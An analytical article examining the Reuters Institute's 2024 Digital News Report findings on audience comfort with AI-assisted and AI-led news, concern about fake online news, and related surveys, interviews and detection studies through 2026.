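# The Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2024 on AI-made news: how comfortable audiences are, and what worries them

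## Who was surveyed in 2024 and what they were asked

In an online survey in 28 countries and territories in early 2024, 36% of respondents said they were comfortable with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from artificial intelligence (AI). The share fell to 19% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight.

The figures come from the *Digital News Report*, a yearly survey of how people find, use and judge the news, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The 2024 edition was the thirteenth and the first with detailed questions about AI in the news, so there are no comparable AI results from earlier years.

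Nic Newman and Amy Ross Arguedas wrote most of the report's material on AI. Newman, who also advises news companies on digital strategy, wrote the executive summary, *Overview and key findings of the 2024 Digital News Report* (2024). Ross Arguedas, a research fellow at the Reuters Institute and a former reporter for the Costa Rican newspaper *La Nación*, wrote the chapter on AI, *Public attitudes towards the use of AI in journalism* (2024). She supplemented the survey with interviews of 45 people in Mexico, the UK and the US. The main sponsor among several was the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for working with news publishers. Google also develops and sells AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

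Partner universities analyse the data for their own countries. One of them, Dublin City University, also has regular input into the topics and questions.

### The sample

YouGov, a British polling company, surveyed 94,943 people online at the end of January and the beginning of February 2024. They came from 47 markets, the report's term for the countries and territories it covers, with about 2,000 people in each. The Australian sample had 2,003 adults, according to The Conversation's *Australians say AI shouldn't produce political news but it's OK for sport* (2024), an article on the Australian partner team's findings.

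The respondents are volunteers from a YouGov panel, whose procedures the Reuters Institute (2018) described more fully with an earlier edition. YouGov recruits panel members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and records basic facts about each new member. For each survey, it selects a smaller group that resembles the population in age, gender, region and sometimes other traits. Only people in that group can open the questionnaire, and each can answer it once. YouGov then weights the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. For example, if men are 48% of a country's electorate but 50% of a sample of 1,000, the answers of the 500 men count as if 480 men had given them, and the answers of the 500 women as if 520 women had.

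The Reuters Institute's 2024 *Methodology* lists quotas for age, gender and region in every market, and for education in all but Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Peru and Thailand. In about a third of the markets, including the United States, Australia and much of Western Europe, YouGov also set quotas for how people had voted in the last national election. *Digital News Report Ireland 2024* (Murrell, English and colleagues, 2024) reports that a second firm, Dynata, carried out a quarter of the Irish survey.

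A sample of this kind is a non-probability sample, meaning nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be included. The conventional margin of error depends on that likelihood, so the Institute does not give one. Instead, as a rule of thumb, it treats differences of two percentage points or less as very unlikely to be statistically significant and generally leaves them out of the text.

For a sense of scale, consider what the margin would be if the sample really were random. When a share *p* of *n* people gives a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is

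1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 2,000 people and a share of 36%, the margin of error is 2.1 points. Comparing two such countries combines the error of both samples, which raises the margin to about 3 points. The two-point rule is therefore a low bar for comparing countries, and a three-point difference between Denmark and Finland, for example, deserves little weight. Chance matters much less for the average of all 28 AI markets, because the same formula gives a margin of under half a point for more than 56,000 answers. The doubts about that average concern which people and countries were included.

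The survey excluded people without internet access, and online panels tend to underrepresent older and less affluent people. The Institute advises readers to treat the results as representative of the online population, not the whole population. The difference matters little in Northern and Western Europe, where typically more than 95% of people are online, but a great deal in India, where 60% are. The Indian sample is also narrower than the country's online population, because it represents younger English speakers. Respondents could choose a Hindi version, but the vast majority took the survey in English. The Institute also warns that the samples in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English speakers, but YouGov did not ask the AI questions in those countries.

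These gaps probably raise the comfort figures. Younger people and people who had heard more about AI were more comfortable with its use in news, and both groups are likely to be easier to reach through an online panel.

### The 28 markets

YouGov put the AI questions to 56,534 people in 28 of the 47 markets. It left out all four African markets (Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa). It also left out Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Turkey, according to a note on slides from the Reuters Institute (2024). The other eight markets it left out were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

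That left 17 European markets: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. The 11 markets outside Europe included the United States, Mexico, Australia and India.

Europe makes up 61% of the 28 markets where the AI questions were asked, against 51% of the full survey (24 of 47, counting Turkey). These European markets are mostly in the richer, western part of the continent, and the Czech Republic and Poland are the only former communist countries among them. Each market contributes about 2,000 people regardless of population, so Norway, with about 5.5 million inhabitants, affects the average about as much as the United States does. A figure such as "19% across 28 markets" therefore describes a typical market on this list, not the opinion of the world's news audience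 or even of the 28 markets' combined population. The Institute warned in 2018 that its all-country figures show only overall tendencies.

The lean towards Europe probably lowers the comfort figures, because respondents in Europe were less comfortable with AI in news than those in the United States. This is the opposite effect to the bias from online panels, but the data don't show which is larger.

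### AI in newsrooms at the time

News organisations had used AI for years where audiences could not see it, for example to monitor trending topics, transcribe interviews and recommend articles. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, drew attention to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Some publishers then began to show their audiences the output of such systems.

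Newman's summary gives several examples from the year before the survey. The Nordic media group Schibsted put AI-generated bullet points at the top of stories in many of its titles. A German publisher used an AI system to write more than 5% of its published stories, under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match KI, the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence. In Mexico, Radio Fórmula introduced three AI-generated newsreaders. One of them, Nat, presented breaking news and analysis on the broadcaster's website and social media channels. Other publishers made illustrations with image generators such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E. Outside established newsrooms, content farms used AI to rewrite other people's news, often without permission and with no human check.

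Ross Arguedas also cites the American magazine *Men's Journal*, which used AI to help write summary pieces from its earlier articles. She says most publishers are cautious, partly because others were criticized for poor disclosure and oversight, and in some cases for publishing inaccurate information.

She also thinks most people had probably not yet seen much news made with or by AI. If so, many respondents were judging a short description of something unfamiliar, and their answers are better evidence of their first reactions than of how they would treat such news once they saw it.

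### The questions

The first of the three questions about AI measured awareness. The University of Bergen's *Reuters Digital News Report Norge* (2024), which lists the Norwegian questions, gives a wording that translates as "How much, if anything, have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" Across the 28 markets, 45% said a large or moderate amount, 40% said a small amount and 9% said nothing at all. The question records how much people think they have come across, but not whether they understand AI or whether they learned of it from the news, from using a chatbot or from science fiction films, which several interviewees mentioned.

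The headline figures come from the second question, which began in English, "In general, how comfortable or uncomfortable are you with using news produced in each ..." Respondents then rated news produced "mostly by artificial intelligence (AI) with some human oversight" (AI-led news) and news produced "mostly by a human journalist with some help from artificial intelligence (AI)" (human-led news). "Using" news is the Institute's general term for reading, watching or listening to it.

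The third question asked about comfort with news on particular topics. The Norwegian questionnaire asked respondents to imagine news "produced mainly by artificial intelligence (AI), with some human oversight" (translated from the Norwegian), and underlined the first part of that phrase. An infographic from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital News Report Ireland 2024* (2024) lists eight topics: politics, crime, local news, business, science and technology, arts and culture, sports, and celebrity or entertainment news. Respondents rated the topics only for AI-led news, so the survey cannot show whether people also mind AI more in political stories than in match reports when a journalist does most of the work.

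For both comfort questions, people could choose very comfortable, somewhat comfortable, neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, somewhat uncomfortable, very uncomfortable or don't know. The "comfortable" share in the results combines the first two answers. Not everyone outside that share was uncomfortable. In the UK, for instance, 10% were comfortable with AI-led news, 63% were uncomfortable, 18% chose the middle answer and 10% did not know.

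People in all 47 markets were asked a separate question about whether they worried about what is real and what is fake in online news. The question did not mention AI.

The second question depends heavily on the phrase "some help", which respondents probably had to interpret for themselves. Newman writes in his summary that AI might assist journalists "in transcribing interviews or summarising materials for research". Those examples do not appear in the English wording on the Institute's slides, the Norwegian question that the University of Bergen lists, or the answer options on the Irish infographic. They seem to be Newman's explanation of the result rather than something respondents read before answering. One person may have pictured a spelling checker and another a chatbot that drafts half the article. The answers therefore do not establish what respondents thought of AI transcription,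 whether they were among the 36% who were comfortable with human-led news or among those who were uncomfortable.

The two descriptions fit some of the newsroom examples better than others. Schibsted's bullet points on top of a journalist's story fit the human-led description fairly well, and Klara Indernach's articles fit the AI-led one if an editor checked them. Nat is harder to place because the descriptions cover who produces the news but not who, or what, presents it.

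The most serious gap is that the Institute did not ask how comfortable people were with news made entirely by journalists, without AI. Only 40% of people across the 47 markets said they trusted most news most of the time, so some respondents are uneasy about news whoever makes it. If 60% had said they were comfortable with wholly human news, the drop to 36% for human-led news with a little help from AI would be 24 points, and that help would seem to lose publishers a lot of goodwill. If the figure had been 42%, the drop would be only 6 points, and most of the reluctance would have had little to do with AI. The 2024 data can show that people preferred human-led to AI-led news, since the same respondents rated both, but not how much comfort was lost when AI entered the newsroom.

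## How comfortable people were with AI-made news, by topic, country and group

In 2024, 36% of people were comfortable with human-led news and 19% with AI-led news, a gap of 17 percentage points. The Reuters Institute found that people were broadly more comfortable than uncomfortable with human-led news, but mostly uncomfortable with AI-led news.

### Topics

Discomfort with AI-led news depended on the subject. Across the 28 markets it ranged from 46% for politics to 27% for sport.

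| Topic | Uncomfortable with AI-led news |
|---|---|
| Politics | 46% |
| Crime | 43% |
| Local news | 37% |
| Business | 35% |
| Science and technology | 33% |
| Arts and culture | 29% |
| Celebrity and entertainment | 29% |
| Sport | 27% |

Newman's summary gives two reasons for this order. Mistakes about sport, arts or entertainment tend to have less serious consequences, and readers may value personalised content more on these topics. The first reason explains the two ends of the list well, but the middle less well. A wrong story about a company's results or a medical treatment can do serious damage, yet discomfort was 8 to 10 points lower for business and science than for crime, and slightly lower than for local news.

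In Australia, 31% of people were comfortable with AI doing most of the work on sports news, compared with 26% for entertainment, 21% for crime and 19% for politics, according to The Conversation. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a similar order in the 2024 round of the Institute's separate six-country survey, with people more comfortable with AI-made news about arts and lifestyle than about politics and international affairs.

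People seem to have been more wary when asked about news in general than about most individual topics. Discomfort with AI-led news in general was 47% in Europe, 52% in the US, 59% in Australia and 27% in Mexico. Those figures cover 20 of the 28 markets, and even if only 20% of people in each of the other eight were uncomfortable, the overall average would be 39%, higher than for six of the eight topics. Perhaps the word "news" makes people think of politics and crime before sport or celebrities. If so, the general figures overstate how uncomfortable people would be with a publisher automating only football results.

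### Countries

Nielsen and Newman's slides for a talk in London, *Digital News Report 2024* (2024), give the full answers for the UK and the US. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025) repeated the question. The table compares the main results for AI-led news. The UK row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Market and year | Comfortable | Neither, or don't know | Uncomfortable | Net comfort |
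|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | 10% | 28% | 63% | −53 |
| US, 2024 | 23% | 25% | 52% | −29 |
| Mexico, 2024 | 26% | 47% | 27% | −1 |
| Europe, 2024 (17 markets) | 15% | 38% | 47% | −32 |
| US, 2025 | 19% | 28% | 53% | −34 |
| Europe, 2025 (25 markets) | 15% | 39% | 46% | −31 |

The Institute described Americans in 2024 as significantly more comfortable with AI in news than Europeans. The comfortable share was 8 points higher in the US, but the uncomfortable share was also 5 points higher, because fewer Americans chose the middle answer or said they did not know. Net comfort was only 3 points higher in the US.

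Three points is within the range that chance alone could produce. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people is comfortable and a share *q* is uncomfortable, the 95% margin of error for net comfort is

1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*)

For the US in 2024 (*p* = 0.23, *q* = 0.52, *n* = 2,023), this gives 3.6 points. In 2025 the order reversed, with the US 3 points below Europe, although the Institute again reported more scepticism in Europe. The European average hardly changed in 2025, even though it covered eight more markets, most of them in eastern and south-eastern Europe. Americans were more divided than Europeans in both years, but neither year shows that they were more favourable on balance.

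Mexico shows the same problem more clearly. Its comfortable share was only 3 points higher than the US share, so the two countries look nearly equal in the first column, but its uncomfortable share was about half as large.

The UK had the lowest comfort with AI-led news in the 2024 survey. In both the UK and the US, 18% chose the middle answer, so a British tendency to answer neutrally cannot explain the difference in comfort between the two countries. They hardly differed on human-led news, though. In the UK, 40% were comfortable with it and 27% uncomfortable, compared with 42% and 30% in the US.

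Newman's summary suggests that national differences may partly reflect how the media cover AI. It notes that critics have called British press coverage of AI overly negative and sensationalist, while American coverage gives more space to the leading role of US companies and to jobs and growth. The survey did not measure what coverage respondents had seen, so the suggestion rests on press coverage matching public opinion in two countries.

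The explanation does not fit the figures very closely. Evidence about the British press does little to explain attitudes in the other 16 European markets, where an average of about 15% were comfortable and 46% uncomfortable. And if hostile coverage had turned British people against AI in general, it should have lowered their comfort with human-led news too. The explanation could hold only if the coverage made people afraid specifically of AI working with little supervision.

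The British may instead have objected so much more to AI-led news than to human-led news because they doubted the human supervision. The description of AI-led news included "some human oversight", which would reassure only people who believe it happens. In the Institute's six-country survey of 2025, 25% of British respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, compared with an average of 33%. This is only a correlation, though, and a general dislike of AI could make people doubt the checks.

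American opinion in 2025 is another difficulty for the media explanation. Comfort in the US fell by 4 points for both AI-led news, to 19%, and human-led news, to 38%. Both falls are larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. In the six-country survey, the share of Americans who expected AI to make society better also fell, by 6 points in a year, and the share who expected it to make society worse rose by 7. American companies kept their leading role over this period. American coverage may have become more critical, but confirming that would require measuring it.

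The 2025 edition covered more of the world and found a much wider spread in comfort levels. Comfort with AI-led news was highest in India (44%), Thailand (39%), Indonesia (37%) and South Africa (34%). It was lowest in Croatia (9%), Belgium, Denmark and Finland (10% each) and the UK (11%). In several of the more comfortable countries, broadcasters and newspapers already used AI presenters. Thailand's Mono 29 channel had an AI anchor called Nong Marisa, and the Indonesian broadcaster TVOne used AI-generated reporters on social media.

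Comfort was also higher in countries where more people got news from chatbots. In India 18% did so weekly, compared with 3% in the UK. The Institute calls this a clear correlation, but the younger English speakers in the Indian sample are likely both to use chatbots and to feel comfortable with AI. The Institute excluded Nigeria and Kenya from the comparison because their samples were younger, but kept India, which had the highest comfort. A correlation between countries also does not show that chatbot users are more comfortable than other people within each country.

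### Age, awareness and trust

Younger people were more comfortable with AI in news than older people in both editions. They also use AI more. In the 2025 six-country survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. But most demographic groups, including the young, preferred news made mainly by people.

In 2024, the Institute found that people who had seen or heard more about AI were more comfortable with both AI-led and human-led news. Among them, 26% were comfortable with AI-led news, twice the 13% among those who had seen or heard less. For human-led news, the shares were 45% and 30%. But people who had heard more about AI preferred journalists to be in charge just as strongly, with a gap of 19 points between their comfort with human-led and AI-led news, against 17 among the rest.

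Familiarity with AI may make people more comfortable with its use in news, but these figures have at least two other possible explanations. People who already like AI may read more about it, or something else, such as age, may affect both awareness and comfort. The Institute found that awareness was higher among younger people, men and the better educated, and that younger people were also more comfortable.

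Age alone could make awareness of AI appear to increase comfort with AI-led news. In a made-up example, 30% of 400 younger people and 10% of 600 older people are comfortable with it. Awareness makes no difference to comfort within either group, but 300 of the younger people and only 200 of the older ones have heard a lot about AI. Among the 500 who have heard a lot, 110 (22%) are comfortable, compared with 70 (14%) of the other 500, an 8-point gap caused entirely by age.

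In Australia, 26% of people who knew a fair amount about AI were comfortable with AI-led news, compared with 11% of those who knew a little and 7% of those who knew nothing. The Conversation also reports that among people who rarely or never followed the news, only 17% had much awareness of AI and only 6% were comfortable with AI-led news. Their answers may have more to do with their lack of interest in news than with AI.

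People who trusted the news were also more comfortable with the use of AI in it, particularly in human-led news, where the gap between them and people who did not trust the news was 24 percentage points in the US and 10 in Mexico. The Reuters Institute thinks trusting audiences probably have more faith in publishers to use AI responsibly. The six-country survey supports this, as 57% of people who strongly trusted the news thought journalists regularly check AI output, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. A simpler explanation is also possible, that people who distrust the news are uncomfortable with all of it, with or without AI.

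### Whether comfort grew as more people used AI

Newman expected in his summary that people who use AI and find it useful "may take a more balanced view of the risks and the benefits". The 2025 survey in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US allows a first test of this, because the Institute had surveyed the same countries a year earlier. The share of people who used generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34%, but the comfort gap widened slightly, partly because comfort with wholly human news rose by 4 points.

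This survey also included the baseline that the 2024 *Digital News Report* lacked:

| How the news is made | Comfortable, six countries, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

Comfort was 19 points lower for news made with a little help from AI than for wholly human news, almost as large a gap as the 22 points between human-led and AI-led news. So the low comfort with human-led news in 2024 was probably not just general unease about the news, though 38% of people in 2025 were not comfortable even with wholly human work. Some of the 19-point gap may come from the format, because a list that runs from all human to all AI can lead people to rate each step lower than the last.

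The phrase "some help" may also have lowered reported comfort. When the Institute named specific tasks, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53% with AI translation, both well above the 43% for unspecified help. Comfort was lower for writing a headline (41%), rewriting an article for different readers (30%), creating a realistic image where no photograph exists (26%) and creating an artificial presenter or author (19%). Comfort with AI writing headlines was up 3 points from 2024, and the other figures were very similar to that year's.

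However, flat results over one year rule out only a rapid rise in comfort, not a moderate effect of using AI. The share of people using AI weekly rose by 16 percentage points. If weekly use raised a person's comfort by 13 points, the difference associated with awareness in 2024, average comfort would rise by 0.16 × 13, or about 2 points, which is too little for the Institute to report.

A longer period tests the same assumption better. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the six countries. It put weekly use at roughly half the population and found attitudes to AI in journalism largely unchanged since 2024. With use up by some 32 points in two years, the assumption predicts a rise in comfort of about 4 points, enough for the surveys to detect. But comfort with wholly AI-made news was 12%, the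 same as in 2025, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Finland was among the least comfortable markets in the 2025 *Digital News Report*, so adding it could have hidden a small rise elsewhere. The surveys also sample different people each year, and only a study that followed the same people could show whether new users change their minds.

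Most people have had more chances to get used to chatbots than to AI-made journalism. Abu-Fadel reports that weekly use of AI to get information rose from 24% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% over the same period, according to the 2026 *Digital News Report*. Seeing publishers' own AI features remained uncommon. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 20% of people in the nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week, almost the same as the 19% who said in 2025 that they regularly saw one.

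People may also be more comfortable with AI when they see a benefit for themselves. Half of those who had come across AI-generated search answers in 2025 said they trusted them, often because the answers were quick and drew on a lot of information. In the 2025 *Digital News Report*, 66% were interested in at least one of eight ways publishers might use AI to adapt news to them. The most popular were shorter versions of articles (27%) and translations (24%). But people can be interested in these features without being comfortable with AI writing the story.

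Expectations of AI-led news itself were less favourable. The same edition asked people how they thought it would compare with news made entirely by a journalist. People who expected it to be cheaper to make outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 29 percentage points, and those who expected it to be more up to date led by 16 points. But more people also expected it to be less trustworthy than more trustworthy, by 18 points, and less accurate and less transparent, by 8 points each. The six-country survey found much the same, and its report concluded that people to some extent expect AI to benefit publishers more than audiences.

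## Concern about what is real and what is fake in online news

In 2024, 59% of respondents across the 47 markets said they were concerned about what is real and what is fake in online news.

Respondents said how far they agreed with one statement, given in full in Reuters Institute slides: "Thinking about online news, I am concerned about what is real and what is ..." The statement does not mention AI or any other cause, so a person might agree because of faked videos, lying politicians, misleading adverts or a newspaper they dislike.

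The statement also doesn't specify whose judgement people are worried about. Someone who is quite sure of their own could agree with it because they worry about everyone else's. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) nevertheless describes concerned respondents as worried about "their ability to tell what is true from what is false".

### The trend and the differences between countries

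| Year | Concerned, all markets |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 54% |
| 2023 | 56% |
| 2024 | 59% |
| 2025 | 58% |
| 2026 | 62% |

People tend to agree with survey statements, so the level of concern in any one year may be somewhat too high. The changes between years are more informative. For a random sample of 95,000 people, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points, so the rises of 3 points in 2024 and 4 points in 2026 are unlikely to be due to chance.

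Concern varied far more between countries than from year to year. In 2024, 81% of respondents in South Africa were concerned, compared with 72% in the US, 70% in the UK, 58% in India, 45% in Norway and 42% in Germany. The South African respondents were mostly younger English speakers, so concern in the country as a whole may not be higher than in the US and the UK.

The slides link the rise to elections. Concern rose 8 points in the US, 6 in South Africa and 5 in India, and all three countries voted later in 2024. An approaching election may well make people more alert to false claims, but American concern had not fallen by early 2025, when it was 73%.

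### How the report connected the concern to AI

In the 2024 report's abstract, Nielsen, Newman and their co-authors call worries about AI-generated content "a contributory factor" in the rising concern. Newman's summary for the Reuters Institute gives examples of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, video or sound that pass for genuine. In one, a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's asked supporters not to vote in a primary election. In another, a campaign video included manipulated photos of Donald Trump. Supporters of both Israelis and Palestinians also posted artificial pictures of the war in the Middle East to win sympathy.

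The survey did not ask people why they were concerned, so the evidence for the connection comes from these examples and the interviews. Most interviewees did not think they had seen such images or videos, although some younger, heavy users of social media thought they now saw them regularly. One of these users, a 20-year-old British man, found the fakes easy to detect but expected them to be indistinguishable from real material within five years. For most of the others, any worry about deepfakes probably came from hearing about them. But their answers are weak evidence of what they had seen, because someone who mistakes a fake for a real photograph will also say they have never seen a fake.

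AI cannot have started most of the concern. More than half of respondents were already concerned in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the share has risen by 8 points since. AI could still have become a new reason for concern among people who would have agreed with the statement anyway, but the series would not show this because it measures how many people are concerned, not why.

The 2026 rise in concern somewhat strengthens the case that AI is a cause. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), concern grew by at least 4 points in every Western European market, including 7 points in Norway, 8 in the Netherlands and 9 in Belgium. Brazil was the only surveyed market where it fell. Such a widespread rise suggests a shared cause, and the Institute lists deepfakes and "AI slop" (low-quality material mass-produced with AI) among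 the likely causes.

However, the report also names politically motivated misinformation and the wider effects of social networks. Western Europe had other shared worries that winter, including the crisis over Greenland's future, which escalated during the survey. Trust in news fell by 3 points to 37%, the lowest since the Institute began measuring it in 2015, and the share of people getting news from social media and video networks rose by 3 points. Any of these could have raised concern even without AI.

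### What people count as fake

People who worry about fake news are often thinking of poor journalism, propaganda and some kinds of advertising. *News you don't believe* (Nielsen and Graves, 2017) drew on eight focus groups of six to eight people each in the US, the UK, Spain and Finland. Participants mostly gave these answers when asked what "fake news" meant to them. Their examples included sensational celebrity and health stories from established outlets, politicians who lie, and political coverage they found partisan. They rarely mentioned false stories made to look like news, and many saw the difference between fake and real news as a matter of degree.

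The 2024 and 2025 editions both use this kind of research to put the concern in perspective. The research fits another result from 2024, that people worried most about false or misleading content in politics, where they are also most likely to see opinions they dislike.

The focus groups are limited evidence about the 2024 answers. They involved at most 64 people and took place years before anyone could make a convincing photograph by typing a sentence. "Fake news" was also a political slogan at the time, which may have steered the discussion towards politicians and the press. As Nielsen and Graves point out, people do not recognise a false story that has deceived them, so the groups could not have named the most successful fabrications.

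In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked people in all markets which sources posed a major threat of false and misleading information online, allowing multiple answers. People most often chose online influencers and politicians or parties in their own country, at 47% each, while 32% chose news media and journalists. Concern about national politicians was higher in the US and Spain (57% each) and Serbia (59%), and concern about influencers was higher in Kenya (59%) and Nigeria (58%). Americans on the political right were much more likely than others to blame the news media.

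AI was not among the seven sources in the Institute's chart, so this result does not show that people feared politicians more than AI. Politicians, influencers and journalists can all use AI to mislead. Someone thinking of the fake Biden call could reasonably have chosen politicians, because the call had a political purpose.

### Confidence and skill

The 2024 survey also asked users of each large social network how easy or difficult it was to tell trustworthy from untrustworthy news there. TikTok had the highest share who found it difficult, at 27%, followed by X at 24%. The shares for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and WhatsApp were only a little lower. Around half of users on each network said it was easy, although the figure for TikTok was 44%.

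Confidence in judging news on particular networks did not match general concern about what is real and fake online. In Germany, 42% of people were concerned, compared with 72% in the United States, yet Germans were less confident than Americans about judging news on X and TikTok. Only users of a network rated it, so the groups are not quite the same, but the contrast suggests that the two questions measure different things. The Reuters Institute thinks the difference in confidence may reflect how officials and the media in each country talk about free speech and online harm.

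Neither question measures how well people can spot unreliable news. Someone who says it is easy may be good at it or may not notice their mistakes, and the Institute says these perceptions "may or may not be based on reality". *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports an experiment with product reviews in which participants were much more confident than their near-random accuracy justified, and the more confident ones did no better than the rest.

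The results are similar for news. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a machine had written each piece of text. The average scores for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of text, the best possible way of sorting the texts by score would be right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate. However, the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people but also at least five judgments per person, which would make more than 5,000.

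People do somewhat better with images, but they tend to assume they are real. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 42% of AI-generated images and 78% of real ones. After practising with examples, they recognised 56% of the AI images and 82% of the real ones.

Even this modest skill would be of limited use if most pictures were real. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures in a person's feed were AI-made, then at the rates before practice the person would correctly call 42 of the AI images fake. They would also call about 202 of the 900 real ones fake, so roughly five in six of the pictures they called fake would be real. General suspicion can therefore lead people to reject true information as well as false information.

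Tests like these may also overstate how well people detect AI-made material in daily life, because participants know that some of what they see is artificial. In one study described in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, people tried to tell whether they were chatting with a person or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not.

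Worrying about fake news does not seem to protect people the way a specific warning does. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans were better than people from other countries at recognising true news about South Africa, but worse at spotting fake articles written by AI. The researchers attributed both results to greater trust, which is surprising given that 81% of the survey's South African respondents said they were concerned about fakes. The study and the survey had different participants, and the study's findings are preliminary, but people can easily worry about fake news in general and still believe a particular fake article.

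### Whether concern goes with discomfort about AI-made news

The country figures give little evidence that people who worry about fakes are less comfortable with news made by AI. People in the UK and the US were almost equally concerned in 2024, yet only 10% in the UK were comfortable with AI-led news, compared with 23% in the US. Concern was even higher in South Africa, but it can't be included in this comparison because YouGov did not ask about comfort there.

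In 2025, concern about what is real and fake in online news was 73% in the US and 54% in Europe, but net comfort with AI-led news was almost the same in both. Comfort was highest in India that year, although concern there had been close to the all-market average in 2024.

Concern about what is real and what is fake in online news rose by 4 points between 2025 and 2026, while comfort with wholly AI-made news stayed at 12% in the Institute's separate survey. That survey covers far fewer countries, though, and comfort was already so low that it had little room to fall.

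Within each country, the people most worried about fakes may still be the least comfortable with AI-made news, even if other national differences hide this in the averages. The same respondents answered both questions in 28 markets, so a simple test would be to compare worried and unworried people within each country. The Reuters Institute chapter on AI breaks down comfort by awareness of AI and by trust in news, but not by concern about fakes.

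Concern about fakes is probably only loosely connected to comfort with AI-made news. The concern is largely about being misled by politicians, influencers and strangers, whereas comfort with AI-made news also depends on whether people trust a publisher to check its work. In 2025, 38% of people said they would turn to a news source they trusted to check a suspicious story, which was the most common answer. Some of them may especially dislike AI writing the news there, while others may trust the same outlet to use AI carefully.

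The two worries probably overlap most over pictures. Ross Arguedas's interviewees objected more strongly to publishers making realistic photographs and video with AI than to any other AI content, even when the publisher disclosed it. She attributes this to people using images as proof that something happened, which is also why deepfakes are effective.

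## What interviews and experiments add to the survey

The 2024 survey measured how comfortable people were with two broad ways of making news, but it did not ask for their reasons or about particular tasks. The Reuters Institute relied on interviews with 45 people for those reasons and for views on particular tasks.

### How the interviews worked

Craft, a market research agency, ran the study for the Institute between 17 January and 8 February 2024, with 15 digital news users in each of Mexico, the UK and the US. *OK Computer?* (Collao, 2024), by the agency's founder, describes three stages. In a first interview, participants talked about their news habits and what they knew and felt about AI. Over the next week they considered 25 uses of AI in news, first as neutral descriptions and then through real examples, some of which they tried themselves. They sorted the uses by how comfortable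 they were with them, and in a final interview they discussed how their views had changed.

Few participants had thought about AI in news before. Most assumed it meant articles written automatically, usually with no human check, and were suspicious at first. By the end they were more favourable on the whole, though nobody had completely reversed their opinion.

### Which uses people accepted

Participants were most comfortable with AI behind the scenes, for jobs such as transcribing interviews, where a journalist would still judge the results. They compared these tools to spell-checkers and voice recorders. They were less comfortable with AI delivering the news in new ways, such as bullet-point summaries, audio versions and chatbots. They liked the convenience as long as a journalist had produced the original story, but some feared that heavy personalisation would leave the public without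 a common set of facts. Participants were least comfortable with AI creating new content.

There were exceptions in both directions. Some participants wanted a person to translate colloquial speech, and some asked who would check an automated fact-checker, but many accepted AI-written reports of sports scores, share prices or election results.

People's acceptance also depended on the medium. They accepted AI-written text most readily, then illustrations and graphics, then photographs, and video least. With pictures, they considered how realistic the image was and how serious the subject was. They had no objection to AI-made maps and saw little harm in a realistic picture of a recipe, but they rejected a realistic war "photograph" even with a label.

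Participants held these preferences partly because of the harm that errors could do. A 24-year-old American thought a wrong football score would have almost no consequences, whereas a mistake in election news could be catastrophic. After more thought, participants concluded that accuracy mattered equally on every topic. Fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift had shown them that celebrity content could hurt people too. They also expected that errors in a publisher's entertainment coverage would eventually make them doubt its political reporting. The large differences between topics in the survey may therefore partly reflect first reactions.

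People also distinguished between reporting facts and interpreting them. They did not believe AI could have experiences, feel empathy or make moral judgements, so they wanted journalists to write analysis, opinion and emotional stories.

Participants also considered who was using the AI. Some trusted established publishers to be careful because a serious mistake could damage the publisher's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Others, especially younger people, trusted news publishers no more than any other source.

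### Traditionalists, sceptics and optimists

Collao sorted the participants into three types. Traditionalists disliked most technological change and knew the least about AI. Sceptics tended to understand it best and worried about bias, copyright and job losses, but good examples could persuade them. Optimists trusted new technology, thought mainly about their own convenience and often accepted AI output without questioning it.

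The survey found that people who had heard more about AI were more comfortable with it. Collao likewise found that people who knew more were generally more positive, but the sceptics, the best-informed of these types, were less positive than the optimists. Learning about AI may lead people who reject it outright to accept it conditionally, without making them very enthusiastic. Collao does not report how many participants belonged to each type, and he cautions that interviews cannot establish how common each type is in the whole population.

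### Which findings rest on the interviews

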